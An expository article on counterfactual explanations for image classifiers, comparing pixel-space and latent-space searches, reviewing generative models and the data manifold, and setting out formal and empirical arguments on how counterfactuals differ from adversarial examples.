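# Counterfactual explanations in pixel space and latent space: adversarial examples, the data manifold and realism

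## What does it mean to search for a counterfactual in pixel space or in latent space?

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is a changed version of an image that the classifier assigns to a different, chosen class. The person receiving the explanation compares the two images and takes the difference as what would have had to change for the classifier to choose that class. The idea came into machine learning through decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that a bank could tell a rejected applicant that an income of £30,000 led to the refusal and that £45,000 would have led to a loan. The applicant learns something usable without needing to understand the model's internal workings, which can involve millions of variables in a modern network.

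A photograph consists of many thousands of numbers, and unlike a person's income, hardly any of them means anything alone. A search for a counterfactual in pixel space edits these numbers directly. A search in latent space edits a code, which a generative model (a network that has learned to produce images) then turns into a picture. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models*, ran both searches on faces from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits labelled with attributes such as hair colour. Each search starts with a face that their classifier labels "not blond" and has to find a version that it labels "blond".

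### The classifier, the loss and the gradient

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class, which one can read as a probability. The search aims for a target class $t$, here "blond", and $f_t(x)$ is the score for that class. Dombrowski and colleagues trained a neural network for this task that labels 94% of unseen test faces correctly. It takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 12,288 numbers. Pixel space has one coordinate for each number, and every possible image is one point in it. At 256 by 256 pixels, the list has about 200,000 entries.

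A loss measures how far the classifier's output is from the desired output. A common choice is $-\log f_t(x)$, which is zero when the target score is 1 and grows without limit as the score falls towards 0. For each coordinate, the gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss changes as that coordinate increases.

Developers train a network by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. A counterfactual search also uses a gradient to reduce a loss, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Wachter and colleagues remark that any optimiser good enough to train the classifier seems to work about equally well for finding the counterfactual.

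### The search objective

Most methods start from some version of one formula. Given the original image $x$, find the image $x'$ that minimises

$$d(x, x') + \lambda\,\ell(f(x'), t)$$

Here $d$ is a distance between the two images, $\ell$ is the classification loss for the target class, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the loss counts relative to the distance. A small $\lambda$ leaves the face almost unchanged and still classified as "not blond", while a large $\lambda$ gets it to "blond" but may change it more than necessary. Wachter and colleagues used the squared difference between the output and the desired output as the loss, and raised $\lambda$ step by step until the two were close enough. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers, gives the constrained version of the problem, which is to find the nearest $x'$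 that the classifier puts in the desired class. The weighted sum turns this into a differentiable objective.

The choice of distance $d$ affects which counterfactual the search finds. Squared Euclidean distance favours small changes spread over every variable, while the sum of absolute differences (the L1 distance) favours changing only a few. Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, with race coded as 0 or 1. Under the plain squared distance, the search returned counterfactuals whose race was 0.3 or −1.0, which satisfy the objective but don't describe any possible student. In this case, the problem was easy to fix by running the search with race fixed at 0, then at 1, and keeping the closer solution.

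That simple repair doesn't work for photographs, because an image can be meaningless even when every pixel has a valid colour value. The problem is the combination of values. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what a viewer would call a small change. Rotating a handwritten digit slightly changes a large share of its pixels, although anyone would call it the same digit. Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu point out more generally, in *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, that distances computed pixel by pixel ignore shapes and spatial correlations.

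### The two update rules

The simplest searches leave out the distance term altogether. They begin at the original, climb the target score in small steps and stop once the score passes a threshold, so that closeness comes from starting at $x$ and stopping early. In pixel space, with step size $\eta$, each step is

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f_t(x)}{\partial x}$$

For the latent version one needs a generator $g$, which turns a code $z$ into an image $g(z)$, and a starting code whose image reproduces the original photograph. Each step is then

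$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\frac{\partial f_t(g(z))}{\partial z}$$

and the counterfactual is the decoded image $x' = g(z)$. The classifier is the same in both rules, with the same weights, and so is the score being climbed. Only the set of numbers open to change differs. A step in pixel space can make one pixel slightly bluer and its neighbour slightly redder, independently of each other. A step in latent space moves the code, and all the pixels that depend on that part of the code move together, in whatever combination the generator learned from its training images. Methods that keep the distance term carry it over in the same way: Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, write the latent objective as a classification loss on the decoded image plus a weighted cost that compares the decoded image with the original.

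Dombrowski and colleagues ran both rules until the score for "blond" reached 0.99. The pixel search produced a face that people cannot tell from the original, and the difference between the two images looks like unstructured noise. The latent search changed mainly the hair, while the facial features and background changed little. The pixel search's result is what the security literature calls an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model misclassifies it, usually by a change people do not notice. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples are different in kind from counterfactuals or are just bad counterfactuals.

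### Inversion and the types of generative model

A latent search starts from a code whose generated image reproduces the given photograph. Finding this code is called inversion, and its difficulty depends on the generative model. The search then decodes the current code, classifies the resulting image, and takes a gradient step on the code, repeating until the score passes the threshold or a fixed number of steps runs out. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) use essentially this loop in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, and point out as a side benefit that a user can watch the intermediate images change gradually from the original to the counterfactual.

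A **variational autoencoder (VAE)** consists of an encoder, which maps an image to a region of latent space, and a decoder, which maps a code back to an image. The two networks are trained to reproduce the input image while keeping the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that nearby codes give similar images. Inversion means running the encoder, but decoding the resulting code gives only an approximation of the original image, often a blurred one.

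A **generative adversarial network (GAN)** trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generated images can be very sharp, but training is often unstable, and the generator may produce only part of the variety in the data. A standard GAN has no encoder, so to find the code for a photograph, one can either train an encoder separately or search for the $z$ that minimises the difference between $g(z)$ and the photograph, usually measured in the internal features of another network. Dombrowski and colleagues note that this search is not guaranteed to succeed. In one of their CelebA examples, the GAN's reconstruction did not show an arm properly, even before any counterfactual step had begun.

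A **normalizing flow** is a network in which every layer can run backwards, so each image has exactly one code, which can be computed exactly. The code must be as large as the image, which takes a great deal of memory at high resolution. The CelebA result with the changed hair came from a flow, so having fewer numbers to adjust can't be the only reason a latent search works.

A **diffusion model** is trained by mixing a random amount of noise into real images and teaching a network to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. The noisy states are usually as large as the image, so a plain diffusion model has no compact code. Latent diffusion models get one by running the whole process inside the compressed space of an autoencoder.

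Counterfactual research began with VAEs, GANs and flows. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid shift since then towards diffusion and flow matching, a related technique that trains a network to predict the velocity at which a point should move from one distribution to another. Newer methods often combine several of these techniques. *CLEAR* (2026), for example, encodes the photograph with a frozen VAE, adds noise to the code, and then uses a flow-matching model and feedback from the classifier to steer the code back to a clean state. The basic pattern is still to encode, edit and decode, but "latent space" now refers to several quite different things.

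Latent codes also vary in size. The StyleGAN family of GANs, popular for faces, uses codes of 512 numbers by default. Goldwasser and Hooker used 64 numbers for handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The generator and the classifier can work at different resolutions. Dombrowski and colleagues generated faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels with a StyleGAN and shrank each one to 64 by 64 before passing it to the classifier.

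### The manifold hypothesis

A grid of 64 by 64 pixels filled with random colours looks like television static, and generating such grids for a lifetime would not produce a face. Each grid is made up of 12,288 numbers, three per pixel. If each number can take 256 values, the number of possible images has almost 30,000 digits, and only a tiny fraction of those images are recognisable faces.

The manifold hypothesis is that real images lie near a surface in pixel space, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A portrait can be changed gradually, by turning the head, dimming the light or lengthening the hair, and the images along the way are other possible portraits. There are many such independent variations, but far fewer than the 12,288 dimensions of pixel space. The manifold is also curved, so the straight line between two real images tends to leave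 it. For example, averaging two portraits pixel by pixel normally gives a double exposure rather than a portrait of a third person.

The definition includes the word "near" because real photographs contain noise. Dombrowski and colleagues model the data as a thin layer around the surface. Nobody has an equation for the surface of all faces, and the evidence that it exists is indirect. When they examined their trained flows, they found that at a typical image the network stretches strongly along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, as one would expect if the data lay on a low-dimensional surface. Because they measured the models, this result is evidence about the data only to the extent that the models fit the data.

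Likewise, the set of images that any trained generator can produce is an approximation of the data manifold, learned from a finite sample, and can omit real images and include implausible ones. Latent search keeps the result within this set, but whether the result is also near the manifold depends on how good the generator is. Pixel search is not restricted to this set, and the direction that increases the score fastest usually leads off the manifold.

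### Four demands, and two senses of realism

Authors list different requirements for a good counterfactual, but four recur. For the blond face, they are as follows.

| Demand | What it requires in the running case | Where the plain objective handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The classifier gives the new image the class "blond" | In the loss |
| Proximity | The new image stays close to the original face | In the distance $d$ |
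| Sparsity | The hair changes and little else does | Only through the choice of $d$ |
| Realism | The new image is plausible as a photograph of a blond person | Nowhere |

How sparse an image counterfactual is depends on whether one counts changed pixels or changed attributes. Making a person's hair blond changes only one attribute but many pixels, since hair fills much of a portrait. Goldwasser and Hooker observe that a penalty on the number of altered pixels would rule out simple global changes such as different lighting. Evaluations therefore often count attributes instead, and *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) includes the mean number of changed attributes among its measures. Even this number can be hard to keep low on CelebA. Bender and colleagues report that the "Blond Hair" label correlates with the labels for female, heavy make-up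 and attractive, and that methods with a single direction of change may alter hair colour and apparent gender together.

The plain objective has no term for realism. Verma and colleagues describe encouraging realism by adding a penalty that grows as $x'$ moves away from the training data. Latent search instead limits the candidates to images the generator can make.

What counts as realistic is less settled than it sounds, because the literature uses the word in two senses. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, require that the counterfactual look like a real image. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, require more. Having noted that the plain objective yields an adversarial example, they add the condition that the new image be sufficiently likely among real images of the target class:

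$$q_t(x') \geq \varepsilon$$

where $q_t$ is the distribution of real images of class $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is some positive constant.

An adversarial example can look natural without looking like its target class. The altered face from the pixel search looks like an ordinary photograph because it looks like the original photograph, but it doesn't look like a blond person because the hair is still dark. (It may not be a natural photograph in the strict geometric sense, since Wachter and colleagues suggest that such images lie slightly outside the space of real ones, by a margin too small to see.) A method judged only on whether its output looks natural could therefore score very well without making any visible change.

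This happens in practice, and using a generator does not by itself prevent it. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a network to produce images from the classifier's internal features, at first using a term that rewarded pixel-level closeness to the source image. The network learned to produce images that resembled the source but carried imperceptible noise, which was enough to change the class. They replaced that term with one that also accounts for the distance to real images of the target class.

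Dombrowski and colleagues tested more directly whether the altered images belonged to the target class. For each altered image, they found the ten closest real images in the dataset and checked their true labels. The neighbours of the latent-space results belonged to the target class more often than the neighbours of the originals or of the pixel-space results, for faces, handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They measured closeness by Euclidean distance between pixels, which is crude for the reasons given above, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Sevellec and colleagues' condition is more precise, but $q_t$ is unknown for photographs, so they too have to approximate it with a generative model trained on examples.

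## Is a counterfactual explanation just an adversarial example under another name?

Security researchers were looking for the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision before anyone offered such changes as explanations. DeepFool, an attack method from 2016, searches for that change. Wachter and colleagues knew this work when they proposed counterfactual explanations, and they called DeepFool's output "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, ask how the same method can be a promising way to explain a network to anyone and also show how brittle the network is.

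### One optimisation problem, two literatures

The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 minimises

$$c\,\ell(x') + d(x, x')$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that reaches zero once the classifier picks the target class, and every pixel has to stay within its valid range. With $c$ renamed $\lambda$, this is the objective from which most counterfactual methods start. Other attacks look different on paper. Projected gradient descent (PGD) raises the classifier's loss as far as it can while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the original. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, treat this as the same objective with a distance that becomes infinite outside the permitted ball. They conclude that nobody can tell a counterfactual method from an attack by looking at the implementation.

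Sharing an objective doesn't guarantee that two methods return the same answer, since each has its own loss, settings and search procedure. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far apart the answers can be. They assume that the classifier's score is linear near the input, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, with the decision boundary at zero. Wachter and colleagues' method then minimises $(f(x') - s)^2 + \lambda\lVert x' - x\rVert^2$, where $s$ is the desired score and $\lambda$ now weights the distance instead of the loss. The best change to the input is

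$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda + \lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

For the same classifier, Carlini and Wagner's attack gives $\delta = c\,w$, and DeepFool gives $\delta = -f(x)\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$. All three methods move the input in the same direction, along $w$, and differ only in how far. If $s$ is zero and $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the counterfactual becomes the DeepFool example. With a suitable $c$, it also matches Carlini and Wagner's example.

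For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper bounds on the distance between the two results. The bound for Carlini and Wagner's attack is

$$\lVert x_{\text{CF}} - x_{\text{CW}}\rVert_p \le \left\lVert \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{ww^\top}{\lambda + \lVert w\rVert^2}\right)(s - f(x)) - cI \right\rVert_p \lVert w\rVert_p$$

and the one for DeepFool has $+\,f(x)I/\lVert w\rVert^2$ in place of $-cI$. These bounds can be loose. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the matrix norm grows because it also covers directions perpendicular to $w$, in which neither method moves. The formulas for $\delta$ therefore make the case for equivalence better than the bounds do.

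The same paper compares two methods that search a latent space. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, encodes the input with a VAE and looks for the smallest change to the code that flips the decision. The natural adversarial example method (NAE), published as an attack, does this with a GAN. C-CHVAE can hold protected features such as age fixed. Without that option, and with the same generator and encoder, the two objectives are identical. Suppose that changing the code moves the generated image at most $L$ times as far as the code moved, and that the two searches succeed at distances $r_{\text{C}}$ and $r_{\text{NAE}}$ from the original code. Each result then lies within $L$ times its own search distance of the decoded original, so the two results are at most $L(r_{\text{C}} + r_{\text{NAE}})$ apart.

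Pawelczyk and colleagues tested how similar the methods are in practice on three tables of personal data: COMPAS (10,000 criminal defendants), Adult (48,842 people, classified by whether their income is above or below $50,000) and German Credit (1,000 loan applications). No result violated the bounds. For COMPAS and Adult, they report the average rank correlation between the changes two methods make to the same person's features, where 1 means both methods order the features identically. The correlations for a neural network classifier were as follows.

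| Counterfactual method | Attack | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues (input space) | Carlini and Wagner (input space) | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Wachter and colleagues (input space) | DeepFool (input space) | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Wachter and colleagues (input space) | NAE (latent space) | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE (latent space) | Carlini and Wagner (input space) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| C-CHVAE (latent space) | DeepFool (input space) | 0.65 | 0.63 |
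| C-CHVAE (latent space) | NAE (latent space) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Methods agree most when they search the same space, whether they come from the literature on counterfactual explanations or on adversarial examples. The latent-space counterfactual method is nearly identical to an attack that also searches latent space, so moving the search there doesn't by itself turn an attack into an explanation.

Part of the agreement comes from the set-up. According to the 2021 preprint of the paper, C-CHVAE and NAE used the same autoencoder, so a correlation near 1 is less surprising. All the methods also used Euclidean distance, although Wachter and colleagues recommend a different one and consider the choice important. The experiments, none of which used images, show that the methods produce similar results when they share a distance, but leave open whether the right distance would separate explanations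 from attacks.

### Unsuitable distances and impossible worlds

Wachter and colleagues give two reasons why adversarial examples make poor explanations despite the shared mathematics. One is that the standard attacks use unsuitable distances. Most of them spread tiny changes over a great many variables, whereas a person can only take in a few changes. Wachter and colleagues suggest starting with

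$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of variable $k$, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data. This is the L1 distance, with each variable rescaled so that a change of £5,000 costs little if incomes vary widely.

Browne and Swift agree that sparse changes are easier to understand but deny that sparsity is enough. Their evidence is the one-pixel attack by Su and colleagues, who found that for most images, changing a single pixel was enough to make a network choose some other class. Nothing could be sparser, and the altered pixel is visible, yet nobody learns from it why the network saw a dog in the first place. (Wachter and colleagues themselves cite the one-pixel attack in a footnote.)

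Russell, one of Wachter's co-authors, later tested a distance better suited to images. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, penalised changes with a perceptual loss, which compares images by a network's internal features as well as by their pixels. The resulting changes were fairly sparse and fell on the objects in the picture rather than the background, so they helped show which parts of an image influenced the classifier. But people still couldn't see them. In this case, a better distance put the changes in more sensible places but didn't make them look like the new class.

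Wachter and colleagues' other reason is that they suspect adversarial images do not come from "possible worlds", a term from philosophy. On David Lewis's account, "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Wachter and colleagues consider it at least as important that a counterfactual comes from a possible world as that it is close to the original. They add that researchers need a better description of the space of natural images before counterfactuals can reliably explain image classifiers.

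Browne and Swift counter that adversarial images work in the physical world. Other researchers have printed them, photographed the prints with poor cameras and found that the photographs still fooled the network. People also live among manipulated images, so an image can be designed and still be possible. This argument is good if "possible" is read literally, but weaker if it means likely to appear among the photographs the classifier learned from, which is the meaning that matters for a classifier. Browne and Swift concede that noise with such specific properties is unlikely to occur by chance.

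### Whether the edited variables mean anything

Browne and Swift reject both reasons and locate the difference in semantics, by which they mean the relation between a variable and something people have a concept for. Income, grade average and body-mass index all correspond to such concepts. If a counterfactual for a hiring decision changes only the applicant's race, it explains the decision very well, though it mostly gives people a reason to reject the decision. The redness of one pixel has no comparable meaning, so telling someone that an image would have been classified as a "building" if that pixel were redder explains nothing. This difference doesn't appear in the computation, because a list of pixel values and a list of meaningful features are the same kind of mathematical object.

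Their remedy is to state the counterfactual in terms of the network's internal units, provided that someone can work out what those units represent. In their invented example, the network labels an image "building" because a hidden unit that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, and would have labelled it "car" if the activation had been 0.87. They admit that working out what a unit represents is far from routine. Some units seem to match a human concept, such as sports balls, but researchers have also found a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

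Whether features have human meaning does not reliably separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples, although it explains why the bank's counterfactual is readable and a list of pixel edits is not. Ballet and colleagues built attacks on tables of meaningful features by changing those that experts consider irrelevant to the decision. Conversely, several methods produce image counterfactuals that people understand without first finding any human concepts inside the network. In the CelebA experiment, for example, the flow lightened the hair without anyone having to name its latent coordinates. The person receiving the explanation sees only the two pictures, so the visible difference between them has to be meaningful, and the coordinates of the search matter only insofar as they help to produce it.

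### The true label and the closest point

Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proposes two formal differences. An adversarial example must be misclassified, meaning the classifier's answer differs from the true label, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

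His loan example shows the first difference without any images. A bank's automated system rejects an applicant. One counterfactual is that the system would have accepted her if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan. She could also get the loan by claiming on the form to own two more pets than she does. Both changes flip the decision, but the extra pets don't affect her ability to repay, so the system misclassifies her in the second case.

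In his other case, a postal service reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels and pays the sender €5 for every item it misdirects. An engineer who generates counterfactuals might find that adding or removing a stroke at the lower left switches the classifier's output between 6 and 5, which suggests that the classifier has learned something sensible about digits. A fraudster would prefer an image of a 0 surrounded by scattered dots, which the classifier reads as a 5 but people still read as a 0. The postal service then misdirects the letter and the fraudster collects the €5.

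To show that counterfactuals and adversarial examples can't be the same concept, Freiesleben imagines a classifier that gives the true label for every input that has one. A search for the nearest image with a different label might still turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9. That 9 is a counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples because it is never wrong. The argument establishes that the definitions differ, but not how often they pick out different images for the imperfect classifiers that people actually use.

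Let $f(x)$ now stand for the class that the classifier chooses, rather than a score, and let $y(x)$ be the true label, usually the one that human experts would give. Freiesleben's definitions are then:

- A **counterfactual** to $x$ is an input $x'$ that minimises $d(x, x')$ subject to $f(x') \neq f(x)$.
- An **adversarial** to $x$ is an input $x'$ with $d(x, x') < \varepsilon$, $f(x') \neq f(x)$ and $f(x') \neq y(x')$.

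An input can be both a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example. Some inputs have no true label, because experts disagree or the image shows nothing, so they can't be adversarial under this definition.

Freiesleben requires the closest point because one that is only close can mislead. Suppose a higher salary alone would get the applicant the loan, but a search returns a point at which both her salary and her gender have changed. She would conclude that her gender counted against her, even if the model ignores it. Freiesleben regards the requirement of the closest point as less essential than misclassification, and Leemann and colleagues drop it, accepting any sufficiently close input that changes the decision.

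The closeness requirement is awkward for images because, under ordinary pixel distance, the nearest image that a standard classifier labels "blond" is almost certainly the original face with faint noise. The face with lighter hair is much further away. So unless we change the distance, the strict definition selects the noisy image as the counterfactual and excludes the lighter-haired face, which people find informative. Freiesleben agrees with Browne and Swift that the choice of distance can't define the difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, but for photographs that choice determines which image his own definition selects. He leaves open the empirical question of whether a better distance would produce fewer adversarial examples.

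Leemann and colleagues tested this on four tabular datasets about law students, loan applicants, homeowners and defendants. They adopted Freiesleben's misclassification criterion and simulated the true label with a separate classifier, which represented a panel of human experts and used only some of the features. They then ran three counterfactual methods and three attacks, and counted how often the altered input changed both the model's prediction and the simulated true label. DiCE, a counterfactual method, and PGD, an attack, usually had the highest rates. The other two attacks often beat the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues, though the attacks tended to make larger changes.

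Changing the distance had a smaller effect than changing the model, and on the law-school data the differences between distances were not statistically significant. When Leemann and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 5 percentage points, but the results became noticeably more adversarial. Training the model to resist attacks helped substantially on the law-school data and less on the others. If these results carry over to images, whether a search returns an explanation or an attack depends less on the method's purpose than on how well the classifier's boundary follows the true one. That is a reason to examine the classifier, but the experiments used small networks and simulated experts, so it is not yet established for photographs.

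Some authors reject the true label as a criterion. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) returns to an early description of attacks as imperceptible, non-random changes, and separates adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the size of the change. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) similarly contrasts imperceptible noise with meaningful changes. This distinction fits the typical pixel-space result well, but it excludes some famous attacks that are visible, such as the adversarial patch, a printed sticker that makes classifiers report a toaster, and attacks that alter a single pixel.

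### A definition by likelihood

Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, go back to possible worlds and make the idea precise. In their framework, a counterfactual and an adversarial example both have to lie within a distance $\delta$ of the original, and the classifier has to give the target class a higher probability than any other. The two definitions differ in one line:

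$$\text{counterfactual: } p_{\text{data}}(x') \geq \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{adversarial: } p_{\text{data}}(x') \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that real images come from. The condition avoids Browne and Swift's objection about printed images, since an image can exist and still be very unlikely, and it needs no human labels. As with the similar condition in *CounterFlow*, the distribution has to be estimated, and Vaeth and colleagues do this with a diffusion model trained on the same data as the classifier. They report how many more bits per dimension it would take to encode the changed image than the original, since less likely images take more bits.

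They tried this on CelebA faces, to which the counterfactuals had to add glasses. The counterfactuals took 0.4 fewer bits per dimension than the originals on average, while adversarial examples made by plain gradient steps in pixel space took 1.1 more, a clear separation. They also built a synthetic dataset, SportBalls, in which each picture shows three balls on a white background and the search has to remove every football. There the counterfactuals took 0.3 extra bits and the adversarial examples 0.4, a difference well within the spread of the counterfactuals' own scores. Yet a viewer could easily have told them apart, because the footballs had vanished only from the counterfactuals. With only four starting images per dataset, neither result is precise, but the second shows that estimated likelihood can miss an obvious visual difference.

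The definition also stipulates that an altered image counts as a counterfactual if it stays on the data manifold and still fools the classifier, however wrong the classifier is about it. Many researchers would dispute this.

### A face that only the classifier calls blond

In the face from the pixel search, the hair is still dark, but the classifier scores the image 0.99 for "blond". For Wachter and colleagues, the image is a counterfactual in the mathematical sense but a bad explanation, because it probably lies outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift would say it fails as an explanation because the edits are to pixels and can't be put into words. Under Freiesleben's definitions, it is adversarial because the person isn't blond. It isn't strictly also a counterfactual, because the search continued to 0.99 after the decision had flipped, but stopping at the boundary could make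 it both.

The likelihood definition gives a less stable answer. The face is adversarial if the noise makes the image improbable enough, as it seems to have done in the CelebA experiment with glasses. But if the noise is so faint that the image stays above the threshold, the face counts as a counterfactual for "blond" even though its hair is dark, because $p_{\text{data}}$ covers all faces and a dark-haired face is likely among them. *CounterFlow*'s condition would exclude this face because it uses only real images of the target class.

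The accounts disagree even more when the change is visible. Suppose a search leaves the hair dark but turns the wall behind the person bright yellow, and the classifier switches to "blond". This is a counterfactual judged by the size of the change, and also judged by likelihood, provided that people do pose in front of yellow walls. Browne and Swift would have to accept it as explanatory, because people know what a yellow wall is. It is adversarial by Freiesleben's criterion, because the classifier is wrong about the hair, but he also lists finding bugs as one purpose for which a misclassified counterfactual is desirable. An engineer would learn more about this classifier from the yellow wall than from a flawless image of the same person with blond hair.

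## Why does the shortest route in pixel space leave the data manifold?

Suppose that all real data lie on a horizontal line in a plane, where $x_2 = 0$. Points to the left of the origin belong to one class and points to the right belong to the other. A classifier computes the score

$$f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$$

and chooses the right-hand class when the score is positive. On the line the second term is zero, so the classifier labels every real point correctly. The weight of 10 makes no difference to any of those labels, and the classifier would fit the data just as well if the weight were 0 or −300.

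Now start at $(-1, 0)$, where the score is −1, and look for the closest point with a score of 1. For a linear score, the shortest change points along the weight vector $w = (1, 10)$. The score has to rise by 2, so the change is

$$\delta = \frac{2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w = \frac{2}{101}(1, 10) \approx (0.02,\ 0.198)$$

The shortest change has a length of about 0.2 and points almost entirely away from the line. A search that must stay on the line has to go from −1 to 1, a distance of 2, which is ten times as far. The unrestricted search ends at about $(-0.98, 0.198)$, so it has hardly moved in the first coordinate, the only one that matters for the true class. The pixel search similarly reached a score of 0.99 for "blond" but left the hair dark.

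The same calculation works for any classifier whose gradient changes little over the distance moved. The gradient $g$ is the sum of a part $g_{\text{on}}$ along the data manifold and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. To raise the score by $\Delta$, the shortest unrestricted change has length $\Delta/\lVert g\rVert$, while the shortest change along the manifold has length $\Delta/\lVert g_{\text{on}}\rVert$. The off-manifold part accounts for $\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2/\lVert g\rVert^2$ of the unrestricted change's squared length, or 99% in the example.

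$g_{\text{off}}$ can be large even without a weight as lopsided as 10, because real images have so many off-manifold directions. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) estimates the dimension of two standard datasets with three methods. The estimates range from 13 to 38 for MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, and from 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs have 3,072 values each. Suppose that the CIFAR-10 manifold has 30 dimensions and that a classifier is equally sensitive in every direction of pixel space. Then 99% of the squared length of the shortest change is off the manifold, and the route along the manifold is again about ten times as long.

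Real networks are not linear, so these formulas are approximations. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) argues that they are good approximations over short distances because the gradient's size changes little between an image and a nearby adversarial example. The paper proves this property of the gradient for two-layer networks in directions perpendicular to the data. The route along the manifold is much longer, so the linear estimate of its length is less reliable.

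### Weights that training leaves alone

In the example, the weight of 10 was simply given. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, showed how ordinary training produces such weights. Their network is

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\ w_i^\top x)$$

and the sign of $N(x)$ gives the class. Each of the $m$ hidden neurons has a weight vector $w_i$ with one entry per input coordinate. These entries start as random numbers with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The output weights $u_i$ are fixed at $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$, and training changes only the $w_i$. All the training images lie in a flat subspace $P$, which leaves $\ell$ directions perpendicular to the data.

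When gradient descent processes a training image, it changes $w_i$ by a multiple of that image. The total change to $w_i$ is therefore a weighted sum of training images, which lies in $P$ because every training image does. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$ keeps its random starting value. Training can't correct this part because it doesn't affect the score of any training image.

Melamed and colleagues then bound the gradient that these leftover weights create. At any image $x_0$ in the subspace,

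$$\left\lVert \Pi_{P^\perp}\!\left(\frac{\partial N(x_0)}{\partial x}\right)\right\rVert \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

The left-hand side is the length of the off-manifold part of the gradient, where $\Pi_{P^\perp}$ projects onto the directions perpendicular to $P$. On the right, $k$ is the number of neurons active at $x_0$, which are those with $w_i^\top x_0 \geq 0$. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random starting weights.

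The form of the bound comes from a sum over the active neurons, each of which contributes the leftover part of its weight vector multiplied by $u_i$. This leftover part has $\ell$ random components, each with variance $1/d$, and $u_i^2 = 1/m$, so the sum over $k$ active neurons has expected squared length $k\ell/(md)$. The theorem guarantees at least half of this.

MNIST gives a sense of the size. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 principal components (the directions in which a dataset varies most) hold 95% of the variance in its 784 pixels. Treating the other 631 directions as off-manifold, and assuming that half the neurons are active, the bound is

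$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{631}{2 \cdot 784}} \approx 0.45$$

A change of length 1 perpendicular to the data can then shift the score by about 0.45. For comparison, an image of 784 pixels with values near 1 has a length of about 28. MNIST fits the assumption only roughly. The remaining 5% of the variance lies in those 631 directions, so training adjusts the weights there somewhat, and the digits lie on a curved surface rather than a flat one.

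A large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee that a small change will flip the decision, because the gradient could shrink along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore also prove that a perturbation perpendicular to the data flips the sign of $N(x_0)$. Apart from its sign, the perturbation's direction is the same for every image, and only its length varies. The theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which they call a technical limitation of the proof. This limitation is severe, because with the MNIST values above, the condition allows at most three hidden neurons.

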